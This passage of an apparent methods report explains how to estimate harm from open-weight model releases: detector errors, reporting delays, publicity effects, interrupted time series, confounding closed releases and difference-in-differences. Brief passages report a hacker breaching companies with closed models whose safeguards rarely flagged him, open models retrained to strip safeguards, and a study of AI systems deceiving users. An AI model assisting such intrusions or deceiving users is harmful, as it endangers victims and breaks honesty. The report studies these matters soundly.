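A simple formula shows how detector errors affect such figures. Let *p* be the true share of machine-written email, *s* the fraction of it that the detector catches, and *e* the fraction of human-written email that it flags by mistake. The detector flags a share *f* = *s* × *p* + *e* × (1 − *p*) of all email, so *p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*). Suppose a detector catches 85% of machine-written emails and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If it flags 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, the true shares are about 60% and 15%. If it wrongly flags 10% of human emails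 instead, they are about 55% and 5%. False alarms matter far more where machine-written email is still rare, so the check against old emails is most useful for business email compromise.

That check can't keep new models from distorting the series. Sublime Security, another email security company, relays a warning that reliable detection may become impossible as machine-written text becomes more like human writing. Suppose models write half of all spam both before and after the release of an open-weight model, but spammers switch to the new model and the detector's catch rate drops from 85% to 70%. If the detector also wrongly flags 1% of human-written spam, the share flagged as AI-written falls from 43% to about 36%, which wrongly suggests that spammers used AI less after the release.

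The real series shows how easily a release date could mislead. Greenberg's *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* describes an increase up to early 2024, a jump in March 2024 and fluctuations since July 2024, the month Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. If the jump had come in August, people would very likely have blamed the model. The actual dates would equally support the implausible claim that the release stopped spammers from adopting AI.

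Even a perfect detector would only measure AI's share of the malicious email that Barracuda caught. That share can rise because spammers use a model to polish messages they would have sent anyway. Hao told Columbia's news service that attackers mainly use AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors, not to change their strategies (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the machine-written emails conveyed no more urgency than the human ones. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the result may not hold elsewhere. An email's text also doesn't show whether an open or closed model wrote it.

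Greenberg's article applies the 51% to "all malicious and spam emails", although the share for business email compromise was only about a quarter of that. The OECD's monitor then logged the press coverage as a single incident in June 2025 (*AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails*, 2025), so a study of more than three years of email added one incident to that month's count.

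### Reports that arrive late

*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looked for cases of AI systems deceiving their users, notes that reports can take days, weeks or months to reach an incident database. Fraud victims may also take months to discover a loss. The latest months in a harm series are therefore the least complete, and they are also the most important months for judging the effect of a recent release.

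Suppose 100 incidents happen every month and the release doesn't affect that number. Of each month's incidents, 40 are on record after one month, 60 after two, 75 after three, 80 after four, 85 after five and 90 after six. A researcher checks the database three months after the release.

| Month | Share on record | Recorded if nothing changed | Recorded if harm rose by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third before release | 90% | 90 | 90 |
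| Second before | 85% | 85 | 85 |
| Last before | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| First after release | 75% | 75 | 94 |
| Second after | 60% | 60 | 75 |
| Third after | 40% | 40 | 50 |

The database contains 255 incidents from the three months before the release and 175 from the three months since, so harm seems to have fallen by 31% when it hasn't changed. If the release had raised harm by 25%, the later months would contain about 219 incidents, and the researcher would still see a fall of 14%. When someone reports soon after a release that little has happened, the reason may be that many incidents haven't been reported yet.

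If the delays are known, a researcher can correct for them by dividing each month's count by the share of its eventual reports that is normally on record at that age. In the example, 40 / 0.40, 60 / 0.60 and 75 / 0.75 all give 100, so the false fall disappears. With the 25% rise, the corrected count for each of the later months is 125. To learn the shares, the researcher needs dated copies of the database, which show how the count for any past month grew as reports came in.

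With those copies, the researcher can also avoid division by comparing the three months since the release, as recorded now, with the three months before it, as recorded on release day. Both counts are equally incomplete, and each would be 175 incidents if nothing had changed.

The newest month's estimate remains uncertain under either method. If incidents happen independently, a count of 40 typically varies by about 6 through chance. Dividing by 0.40 to correct for late reports raises that variation to about 16, compared with 10 for a complete count of 100. A careful study would leave out the newest month or wait for more reports.

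The correction fails if the release changes how fast reports arrive. Suppose harm stays at 100 incidents a month, but publicity about the model makes victims and journalists report faster, so that 60, 75 and 80 of a month's incidents are on record after one, two and three months. Dividing by the old shares of 40%, 60% and 75% gives estimates of 150, 125 and 107. These total 382 instead of 300, a false rise of 27%. If investigators are overwhelmed and reports slow down, the correction gives estimates that are too low and can hide real harm.

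Dated copies can reveal a change in reporting speed. Under the old pattern, a month's count grows by half between its first and second month on record, from 40 to 60. Under the new pattern, it grows by only a quarter, from 60 to 75. The researcher can then estimate new shares, though not yet for the latest month, which has only one count. But if people report 20% more incidents at every stage, counts of 40, 60 and 75 become 48, 72 and 90. These grow in the same proportions as before, so delay data alone can't distinguish the increase in reporting from a real 20% rise in harm.

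### More attention, more incidents

Such a rise in reporting is quite likely after a famous release. When attention to DeepSeek-R1 peaked in late January 2025, journalists and security researchers had a reason to look for misuse of it. A police officer or editor who has just read about AI scams may also classify a case as AI-related when they would have called it ordinary fraud a month earlier. Victims who recognise their own experience in the news may report it for the first time.

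Suppose criminals commit 1,000 frauds with AI every month and an incident monitor records 5% of them. If publicity raises that share to 7%, the monthly count rises from 50 to 70, a 40% increase, even though the number of frauds hasn't changed. Search effort especially affects counts of software flaws, whose disclosures surged in autumn 2026, because a flaw enters the record when somebody finds it, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

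*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that familiarity can have the opposite effect, with individual incidents attracting less coverage once AI systems become routine. It also suggests that this growing underreporting probably far outweighs the attention effect. That may be true over several years, but in the weeks around a big release, a burst of attention seems the bigger problem.

Comparing incident counts with the volume of AI news can show when a rise in reports may be due to greater coverage. Suppose a monitor lists 50 incidents in the month before a release and 80 in the month after, while AI stories double from 1,000 to 2,000. Incidents have risen by 60%, but relative to AI stories they have fallen from 5% to 4%. Neither figure measures the change in harm. If most of the new stories were about share prices, as many were in R1's case, they probably did little to uncover incidents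 such as fraud, and dividing by them overcorrects. If they were about fraud, some may have been written because fraud increased, and dividing by them removes part of a real effect. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks 14 themes by their proportion of coverage. This filters out general growth in reporting, but a theme's proportion can fall merely because another theme is getting more attention.

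Incident dates are more revealing, because publicity prompts people to report old cases as well as new ones. If complaints rise in February and many of them concern frauds from the previous October and November, publicity probably caused part of the rise. This check requires a series that records when each harm happened, not only when somebody reported it.

Records that don't depend on human reports provide a separate check. The scam-baiting project that Siadati and colleagues evaluated got many of its scammers' addresses from honeypots, which are decoys set up to attract scammers. A fixed set of decoy inboxes receives scam emails whether or not people have been reading about AI. If complaints jump after a release but the decoys receive no more scams than before, greater public attention is the more likely cause. The check works best for mass mailings, because a fraudster who researches a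 particular finance director won't write to a decoy.

### The 1,265% rise in phishing

Automatic records can still mislead if the system behind them grows. The best-known example is the claim that phishing rose by 1,265% after ChatGPT. It comes from a press release of 30 October 2023 announcing the annual report of SlashNext (2023), a company that sells protection against phishing emails. SlashNext gave that figure for malicious phishing emails "since Q4 2022", and reported an average of 31,000 attacks a day over the 12 months to September 2023. Its chief executive, Patrick Harr, said that the timing was "not a coincidence".

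A rise of 1,265% means the phishing count grew almost 14-fold. If it grew by a steady percentage each quarter and averaged 31,000 a day, it rose from around 5,500 a day to 74,000. That could reflect more phishing or more scanning, depending on how many messages SlashNext examined each quarter. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext’s 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out that the company didn't disclose this number. If SlashNext was scanning five times as many messages by the end because it had gained customers, phishing per message rose by only 173%.

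SlashNext's data also has a weak starting point, because ChatGPT appeared two months into the first quarter measured, leaving no earlier trend to compare with. Phishing was already rising by then. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, cite the security company Zscaler's finding that attacks increased by 47.2% in 2022, a year that was almost over when ChatGPT appeared.

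Bethany and colleagues report that the security team at a large US university dealt with 1,947 phishing incidents in 2022 and 2,245 in 2023, an increase of 15%. SlashNext's figures imply that phishing in the first three quarters of 2023 averaged roughly seven times its level in late 2022. One university may not be representative, and its incidents include only attacks that got past the filters. But to reconcile the two sets of figures, the filters would have had to become about six times better within a year. Bethany and colleagues suggest that language models may be to blame for the 15% increase. This is a more believable figure, but they are making the same inference from timing.

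The spam study allows a more direct test of AI's role. If phishing became almost 14 times as common, about 93% of it by the end was extra. SlashNext classed 68% of phishing as business email compromise, so even if all other phishing was extra, nearly nine in ten business email compromise messages were too. If language models wrote the extra messages, they should have written about that share of business email compromise in autumn 2023. Hao and colleagues estimated the share at 14% a year and a half later. The two companies protect different customers, detectors miss some machine-written text, and AI can help criminals in other ways. Even so, the gap is far too large for AI-written email to be a credible explanation for the reported increase. Growth in SlashNext's scanning or better detection seems more likely, though outsiders can't confirm this without the missing totals.

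### Private use leaves no log

OpenAI can look for phishing among ChatGPT users' requests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of misuse they have detected. The developer of an open-weight model receives no logs of private use, so it cannot publish similar accounts of that use. Companies that host open-weight models could keep logs and report what they find.

Outside investigators have to infer a model's involvement from the traces an attack leaves. In August 2025 Microsoft detected a phishing campaign against US organisations and concluded from the malicious code that a language model had written it. According to Sublime Security, the signs included overly descriptive variable names and a needlessly elaborate structure. These signs suggest that a model was involved, but they don't show whether it was open or closed.

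The total number of publicly recorded cases can fall while fraud rises if offenders switch from closed services to open-weight models. Suppose criminals commit 1,000 frauds with closed models and 1,000 with open-weight ones. Closed providers detect and publish 5% of theirs, while investigators trace 0.5% of the others to an open-weight model. The public record then contains 50 closed cases and 5 open ones. Now suppose a new open-weight model is released, and criminals use it for 400 additional frauds and for 200 that they would otherwise have committed with closed models. Total fraud rises by 20%, from 2,000 to 2,400, but the number of recorded cases falls by 13%, from 55 to 48 (40 closed and 8 open).

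News coverage probably adds to the imbalance. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors, warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the paper's sample of US-registered firms except Google's owner, Alphabet. Some of that must reflect how many people use ChatGPT. But a reporter who suspects that AI wrote a scam email is much more likely to think of ChatGPT than GLM-5.3, and databases may record a scam app built on an open-weight model under the app's name alone.

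A short list of crimes traced to open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that such crimes are rare, and a longer list for closed models doesn't show that they are more dangerous. When police seize a fraudster's computer, they can see which models are on it. If they noted this routinely, researchers would have a record of private use that doesn't depend on the developer.

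## Comparing before with after while closed models also improve

A before-and-after comparison can mislead even when the harm data are complete and correctly dated, because harm may have been rising before the release. Suppose a country records 100 frauds in January and 4 more each month than the month before, reaching 144 in December. A developer publishes an open-weight model at the end of June. The monthly average rises 22%, from 110 for January to June to 134 for July to December, but the release had no effect, since frauds increased by 4 a month both before and after it. Wherever an analyst splits the year, the later average is 24 higher than the earlier one, so the same comparison would wrongly suggest that a release on any other date had caused harm.

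### Fitting the trend first

An interrupted time series avoids this mistake. The researcher fits the trend before the release, extends it past the release date, and checks whether the later counts depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard version, which in its corrected form is:

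Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

- Yₜ is the number of incidents in month t.
- T is the number of months since the series began, and T₀ is its value when the "after" period starts.
- Xₜ is an indicator, which equals 0 before the release and 1 after it.
- β₀ is the level at the start of the series.
- β₁ is the trend, or how much the count changed each month before the release.
- β₂ is the step, an immediate jump or fall at the release.
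- β₃ is the change of slope, or how much faster the count rises each month after the release than before it.

A regression finds the values of β that best fit the data. In the fraud example, β₀ is 100, β₁ is 4, and β₂ and β₃ are both correctly estimated as zero. If the release had immediately added 20 frauds a month, β₂ would be 20. If it had made the count climb by 6 a month instead of 4, β₃ would be 2. The estimated effect in any later month is β₂ + β₃(T − T₀), and adding up these monthly effects gives the total over the period.

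The 2016 tutorial printed the last term without subtracting T₀, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) published a correction because readers could misinterpret the results. If the release only raises the slope, by 2 a month from the seventh month, the uncorrected equation fits the same counts equally well but gives β₂ as −12. A reader might then conclude that the release immediately prevented 12 frauds.

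The tutorial's example is close to the best case for this kind of study. Italy banned smoking in public places on 10 January 2005, and the researchers had 59 months of data on hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies. The ban had a clear start, it applied to the whole country, and earlier evidence suggested that the immediate heart risk from smoke fades quickly. The researchers estimated that admissions fell by 11%. Even under these conditions, they list other changes that might have affected the figures, such as a new test for heart damage that Italian hospitals had been introducing since 2000.

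Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise researchers to decide what kind of effect they expect, such as a step, a change of slope, a delayed change or a temporary one, before they look at the outcome. Someone who tries all of these and keeps the best fit is likely to mistake chance for an effect. For Llama 3.1 405B, the hardware requirements make a slow build-up more likely than a step.

The researcher still has to choose the counterfactual. In the earlier example, where a rival was three months behind, the regression estimates a permanent increase of 20 frauds a month. The effect of the one release stops after three months, but the researcher can't see that in the harm series.

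### When the trend bends

Steady improvement in closed models doesn't bias an interrupted time series estimate. If better closed models and a growing number of users add 4 frauds a month throughout, β₁ includes that increase. The estimate becomes unreliable if the pace of the increase changes near the release.

AI use has grown by varying amounts from month to month. Taboga (2026) estimates in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many companies' models, handled 0.53 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the week R1 came out and 7.49 trillion in the corresponding week a year later. Traffic to closed models from the four leading US developers grew about 14-fold, from 0.34 to 4.61 trillion tokens, while traffic to all other models, including open ones, grew about 15-fold. One marketplace may not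 be typical, but these figures suggest that R1 arrived while use of both groups was growing rapidly, so some rise in misuse during 2025 would have been likely even without R1.

Growth of this sort can bias a regression that assumes a straight-line trend. Suppose frauds start at 100 a month and grow by 10% every month, and a release halfway through the year has no effect. A straight line fitted to the first six months predicts about 1,210 frauds in the next six. The actual number is about 1,367, so an analyst using the regression would wrongly attribute about 157 frauds to the release.

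The usual remedy is to model the logarithm of the count, which turns constant percentage growth into a straight line. But if growth is really linear, this model predicts too many later incidents and can hide a real effect. Over six months the two patterns look much alike, particularly in noisy data, so the researcher needs a long series from before the release to choose between them. A long series also helps account for seasonal patterns, because with data from a single year, nobody can distinguish an effect that starts in July from something that happens every summer.

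*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found a trend of this kind when studying ChatGPT's influence on scientific writing. It fitted interrupted time series to features such as punctuation and word length, with a break in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. When the researchers moved the break to January of earlier years, they often found changes in the same direction, which they take as a sign that the writing was already drifting. In AI papers, a false break in January 2021 gave half as large a change in em dash use as the real one. The real date produced the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons, so ChatGPT probably mattered, but testing only that date would have overstated its effect.

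### Other releases in the same weeks

Closed models also improve in jumps, when a company releases a new one, and some of these releases come very close to the open releases that people want to study. The table lists some of the releases within 30 days of Llama 3.1 405B (23 July 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (20 January 2025).

| Date | Release | Access | Distance from the open release |
|---|---|---|---|
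| 18 July 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini | Closed | 5 days before Llama 3.1 405B |
| 23 July 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Open | Same day as Llama 3.1 405B |
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Open | Over 3 weeks before R1 |
| 15 January 2025 | iFlytek's Spark Deep Reasoning X1 | Closed | 5 days before R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 | Closed | Same day as R1 |
| 22 January 2025 | ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro | Closed | 2 days after R1 |
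| End of January 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL | Open | Over a week after R1 |
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI's o3-mini | Closed | 11 days after R1 |
| 2 February 2025 | OpenAI's Deep Research | Closed | 13 days after R1 |

The dates for summer 2024 come from the developers' announcements, OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* (2024) and Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024). Most of the dates around R1's release come from *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), which Mercer, Spillard and Martin wrote at the Alan Turing Institute within weeks of the release.

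GPT-4o mini is a serious rival explanation for anything that amateurs did in August 2024. On 18 July it replaced the much older GPT-3.5 for free users of ChatGPT. Programmers could use it for less than 40% of the price of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meta's 405B model was stronger, but Meta warned that it would be challenging for the average developer to use. An unskilled fraudster was therefore more likely to notice the change in ChatGPT.

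The 30-day limit is arbitrary, and it leaves out Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 33 days before Meta's 405B model. On Epoch AI's general capability index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, while Meta's model and OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May of that year, both score 128. At least two closed models of about the same strength were therefore available before Meta published its weights, and people were presumably still starting to use them in July and August.

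The overlap is closer still for R1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem in steps before answering). Mercer and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of OpenAI's o1. According to OpenAI (2025), o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science at the medium setting used in ChatGPT, and was the first reasoning model available to free users. Within eleven days, the public gained free access to two models that reasoned roughly as well as o1, one open and one closed.

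Data from cybercrime forums show a similar overlap. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) sorted forum threads into 122 topics and counted them by month. Four groups of AI topics, including automated article writing and the detection of AI text, shifted after ChatGPT's release and around the time of Claude 2, Google's Bard and LLaMA. Of these models, only LLaMA had weights available to the public. GPT-4, also closed, followed LLaMA within weeks. An analyst who marked only LLaMA's release date could easily attribute to it changes that the closed models produced. The thread counts also measure what people discussed, which may differ from the crimes they committed.

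### Why no regression can separate R1 from o3-mini

An analyst would naturally put both releases into the equation. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a methods paper on learning losses during the pandemic, shows how to add a second event with its own indicator, step and change of slope. If X₁ is the indicator for R1's release and X₂ the indicator for o3-mini's, the step terms become β₂X₁ + β₄X₂.

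Many harm series are monthly. Both models came out in January 2025, so a study whose "after" period begins with the first full month starts it in February for both:

| Month | X₁ (R1) | X₂ (o3-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| February 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| March 2025 | 1 | 1 |

The columns are identical and remain identical in every later month, so the equation contains only the sum (β₂ + β₄)X. If fraud jumps by 30 a month in February, the data fit equally well whether R1 added 30 and o3-mini nothing, each added 15, or R1 added 50 while o3-mini helped defenders enough to prevent 20. The data can't separate the two models' changes in slope either.

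Ten more years of data, or the same data from fifty countries, would not help because the two indicators would still match in every row. Statistical software typically drops one of them and reports the whole 30 as the effect of the other. An analyst who leaves out the o3-mini indicator gets the same figure for R1, with no warning from the software.

An analyst could try to separate the two models' effects by coding January as the fraction of the month each was available, 12/31 for R1 and 1/31 for o3-mini. The indicators would then differ only in January, so how the combined step is divided between the models would depend entirely on that month's count. Chance alone typically moves a count of 100 by about 10. If the combined step is fixed at 30, 10 extra frauds in January would shift about 28 of the 30 from o3-mini to R1.

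Public health researchers know this problem well, because governments often pass related laws together. In *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate*, Matthay, Hagan and colleagues (2021) examined 13 databases of social policies on subjects such as tobacco, cannabis and family leave. For 65% of the policies, the other policies in the same database explained more than 90% of the variation in where and when governments adopted them. In simulations, this overlap raised the variance of the estimated effects by a median factor of 57. A margin of error grows with the square root of the variance, so a margin of 10 incidents would grow to about 75.

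Those researchers could at least compare places that adopted a policy at different times. Studies of open-weight models mostly lack that comparison because the weights reach most of the world on the same day.

The effects of two events can be estimated separately when the events are far enough apart. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures*, a study of chickenpox in the Chinese city of Shengzhou, used 204 months of data to estimate the effects of a new vaccination schedule from July 2014 and of pandemic measures from January 2020. Only the new schedule was in force for the 66 months between those dates, so its effect could be measured on its own. In contrast, o3-mini was released only eleven days after R1, and the public hardly noticed R1 for the first seven of those days.

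When policies always arrive together, Matthay and colleagues suggest estimating their combined effect. Here, that would mean estimating the combined effect of all the reasoning models released around the end of January 2025. A researcher could defend that estimate, and it might help a police force plan its budget, but it would be of little use to a government deciding whether companies may publish weights, because it would include harm from closed models.

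An open release can also affect when closed models come out. Axios ran the headline *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025), and Mercer and colleagues describe o3-mini as a response to R1. If R1 caused OpenAI to release o3-mini a week early, any additional harm from o3-mini during that week is part of R1's effect, and a regression that removed it would underestimate that effect. But OpenAI had already previewed o3-mini in December, so the model would almost certainly have come out around the same time anyway. Most of o3-mini's effect should therefore count as confounding.

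The same question came up in July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Some commentators speculated that American companies hold back finished models to release when a competitor does, but Taboga found no public evidence of this.

### Short windows and slow adoption

A researcher can exclude some rival releases by studying a shorter period around a model's release. For R1, a study that ends on 30 January excludes o3-mini and Deep Research. It still includes Doubao-1.5-pro, and no window can exclude Kimi k1.5, which came out on the same day as R1. R1 also didn't get public attention until 27 January, so the study would cover only four days in which newcomers could have used it to cause harm.

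People can take far longer than that to adopt a new tool. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) tracked em dashes, which language models use a lot, in medical preprints on medRxiv. The share of papers containing em dashes stayed at around 4% for three quarters after ChatGPT's release, doubled in 2024, and reached 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. The regression showed no jump at the release, but it did show a large change in slope. A study that ended in September 2023 would have concluded that ChatGPT had no effect on em dash use.

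Politicians' staff seem to have taken even longer to adopt AI. In *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026), which covers more than 146,000 press releases, em dashes were only about 10% more frequent in 2024 than in 2023, but their frequency almost doubled in 2025. Dashes are an imperfect measure of adoption, because newer models may use more of them. Criminals with money at stake may also move faster than medical researchers. But if they took even half as long, a 30-day window would miss nearly all of a release's effect. A two-year window would capture that effect, but it would also include the effects of every other model released in those two years.

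Financial markets should be the best case for a short window, because traders react within seconds and share prices are reported immediately. Taboga, of the Bank of Italy, compared how markets moved around the releases of R1 and Kimi K3. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 1.5% in both windows, each only a few days long.

Taboga followed market commentary in setting the dates of those windows and calls their exact boundaries "somewhat arbitrary". Prices moved almost immediately after Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, but after R1's release on 20 January they moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, once usage figures and outside analyses had circulated.

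Other news still came out during both windows. Companies were reporting earnings each time, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chipmakers while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. Taboga therefore describes the falls without attributing them to the releases. The falls can't serve as upper limits on the releases' effects either, because if good earnings were raising prices while a release lowered them, the release's effect was larger than the observed fall.

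Harm researchers, whose series are slower and less complete than share prices, are in a worse position than this.

The contrast between more and less exposed companies is better evidence than the index, which fell 1.5% both times. Nvidia lost 17.0% in January 2025 but only 4.6% in July 2026, when Zhipu AI, a direct competitor of Moonshot AI, lost 35.1%. A war or an earnings season might well move the whole market, but it is much less likely to reduce the value of one Chinese AI developer by a third. Taboga still treats this pattern as an interpretation, not as proof of cause.

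### Closed services whose safeguards fail

Closed models complicate the before-and-after comparison because of when they were released. They also complicate it if criminals can misuse them in much the same way as open models, and there is evidence that some criminals do.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes one hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren thinks the same hacker could now manage with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model. If so, and the hacker switched, the break-ins would be recorded as involving an open-weight model, but the number of victims would be the same.

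This is one case, and it came to light because the hacker was careless. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which draws on traces left by a larger set of attackers, also found that safeguards provided little protection. But both accounts are biased toward people who kept using AI, because someone who gave up after a few refusals would leave little for an investigator to find. Safeguards therefore probably stop more misuse than such cases suggest.

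Direct tests of AI models on fraud tasks support that. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) examined romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Models gave little practical help unless users worked hard to defeat the safeguards, and the most useful answers came from two open-weight models retrained to remove those safeguards. This evidence suggests that a closed service is a poorer substitute for an open model in fraud than it was for Uren's hacker. The release of an open model could therefore increase one crime more than another, even if criminals used the model equally for both.

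The effect of failing safeguards on a before-and-after study depends on whether anything changes when the open-weight model is released. Suppose a country has 300 frauds a month, and a new capability would add 20 if offenders could use it freely. A closed service already offers the capability, and enough offenders get past its safeguards to cause 15 of those 20. The country therefore records 315 frauds a month before anyone releases an open-weight model with the same capability.

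| Closed services in the month of the release | Frauds before | Frauds after, without the release | Frauds after, with the release | Measured rise | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 315 | 315 | 320 | 5 | 5 |
| Another closed model comes out and adds 10 frauds | 315 | 325 | 330 | 15 | 5 |
| The closed company repairs its safeguards completely | 315 | 300 | 320 | 5 | 20 |

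When nothing else changes, the measured rise correctly measures the effect of the open release. The capability accounts for 20 frauds a month, but the release adds only 5 because the closed service already enabled most of the 20. The small rise therefore doesn't show that the capability is nearly harmless.

If another closed model comes out in the same month, the measured rise is three times the true effect. Defenders of open models usually have this error in mind, and it is a reasonable worry for R1 because closed models came out around the same time.

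In the last row, the comparison understates the harm, an error that is easier to miss. Without the open release, the repair would have reduced fraud to 300. With it, offenders move to the open model and fraud rises slightly. The comparison includes only that rise, which is a quarter of the harm the release caused, and leaves out the reduction in fraud that the release prevented. To detect this error, a researcher needs to know when closed companies strengthened or weakened their safeguards, as well as when they released new models, and companies can change safeguards without announcing it.

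## Building a difference-in-differences study

A regression on one harm series can't separate the effect of R1's release from that of o3-mini's. A second series can help if R1's release affected it much less and everything else affected both series about equally. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the less exposed series from the change in the more exposed one over the same period.

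### Four averages

Suppose a study produces these monthly averages:

| | Before the release | After the release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed harms | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Control harms | 80 | 100 | +20 |

The release's effect is 150 minus the level that exposed harms would have reached without it. Nobody can observe that level, so the researcher borrows the change in the controls. If exposed harms would also have risen by 20, they would have reached 120, and the release added 30:

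(150 − 100) − (100 − 80) = 30

Suppose harms start at A in the exposed group and B in the control group. The release adds E to the exposed group only, and everything else adds C to both groups. Exposed harms then go from A to A + C + E, and control harms go from B to B + C. Subtracting "before" from "after" in each group removes A and B, and subtracting the control group's change from the exposed group's change removes C, which leaves E. Closed models, the season and the economy are all part of C, so they don't bias the estimate as long as they add the same amount to both groups.

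Without the release, the two groups might instead have grown by the same percentage. The controls rose by 25%, so exposed harms would have reached 125, and the release added 25, or 20%. The same four numbers therefore give an effect of 30 or 25, depending on the growth assumption. Percentages usually make more sense when the groups differ greatly in size, since a crime with 50 cases a month is unlikely to rise by as many cases as one with 10,000. The researcher should choose the assumption before seeing the results.

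Neither version corrects for a change in reporting that affects only one group. If publicity about the release raised reporting of the exposed harms by a further 10%, the release itself increased incidents by about 9% (1.20 / 1.10 = 1.09), not 20%. That is about 11 incidents a month, less than half of the study's estimate of 25.

### Three assumptions and how they fail

The method depends on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the release, even if they started at different levels. Closed models could break this assumption because R1 and o3-mini make mostly the same crimes easier. If closed models added 15 to the exposed harms and nothing to the controls, then half of the estimated 30 is not due to open weights.

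The study also assumes that nobody reacts before the start date, which leaks, previews and announcements make doubtful. If warnings about a coming model lead companies to repair their software early, and this cuts the exposed average before the release from 100 to 90, the subtraction gives 40 instead of 30. If criminals already have a leaked copy, the estimate is too low instead. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) advises adjusting the start date for treatments that people know about in advance. For R1, this could mean going back two months to the preview of November 2024.

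Finally, the release must not affect the controls. This assumption can easily fail, because criminals may switch from control crimes to exposed ones. Suppose that without the release both groups would have risen by 30, to 130 exposed crimes and 110 control crimes. The release adds 10 new exposed crimes and also leads offenders to replace 10 control crimes with exposed ones. The recorded counts are then 150 and 100, exactly as in the table, and the estimated effect is 30. The true effect on exposed crimes is 20, and the release raised total crime by only 10.

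Companies also react to releases. Taboga notes that American companies released their own open-weight models after R1, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. A control group of people who use only American models would therefore soon be affected too.

### When everyone gets the model

Many difference-in-differences studies compare places where a law changed with places where it didn't. But published weights reach nearly everyone on the same day, so there is no untreated group, and the study has to compare more exposed groups with less exposed ones.

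Economists faced this problem when the United States raised its federal minimum wage in 1991, because the change applied to all workers. David Card compared states by the share of teenagers who had earned less than the new minimum, and so had the most to gain from it. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) uses Card's study to introduce designs of this kind, then shows that they need a stronger assumption than most researchers realise.

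A study might compare two types of fraud, one highly exposed to a new model and one slightly exposed. Without the release, each would have risen by 20 cases a month. With it, the highly exposed type rises by 50 and the other by 30, so the true effects are 30 and 10. The study can measure only the difference between these effects, 20, which in this example understates the effect on the highly exposed type by a third.

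It is tempting to say that the additional exposure caused those 20 cases. But the two types of fraud may attract different offenders. If the highly exposed type attracts well-organised gangs, even slight exposure might have added 25 cases there. The gap then has two parts:

- 30 − 25 = 5 cases that the additional exposure caused
- 25 − 10 = 15 cases that reflect who the offenders are

Callaway and colleagues call the second part selection bias. To rule it out, a researcher has to assume strong parallel trends, which here means that the highly exposed fraud would have changed as much as the slightly exposed fraud did if its exposure had been just as slight. Ordinary parallel trends concerns only what would have happened without the model. The strong version also covers how different offenders respond to it, and data from before the release can't test that part because nobody had the model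 yet.

A researcher who knows how many offenders in each group took up the model can recover the full effect. Suppose 15% did so in the highly exposed group and 5% in the other. Dividing the gap of 20 cases by the 10-point difference in uptake gives 200 cases for complete uptake. The effect on the highly exposed group is 15% of that, or 30 cases, which is correct. *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (2015) shows that when uptake changes in the control group too, this calculation works only if the treatment has the same effect in both groups. If the few users in the slightly exposed group did no harm with the model, the effect on the highly exposed group was 20, not 30.

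Researchers often summarise such data with a single slope, the additional harm per unit of exposure. Callaway and colleagues show that this can be misleading. They re-examined a study of a 1983 change in how Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, paid hospitals, and found that a plain comparison of affected and unaffected hospitals gave an estimate 50% larger than the slope implied. A slope suits open-weight models even less, because a gang with half the memory that Llama 3.1 405B needs can't run the model. It is safer to sort harms into a few exposure bands and report the change in each.

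### Which controls are credible

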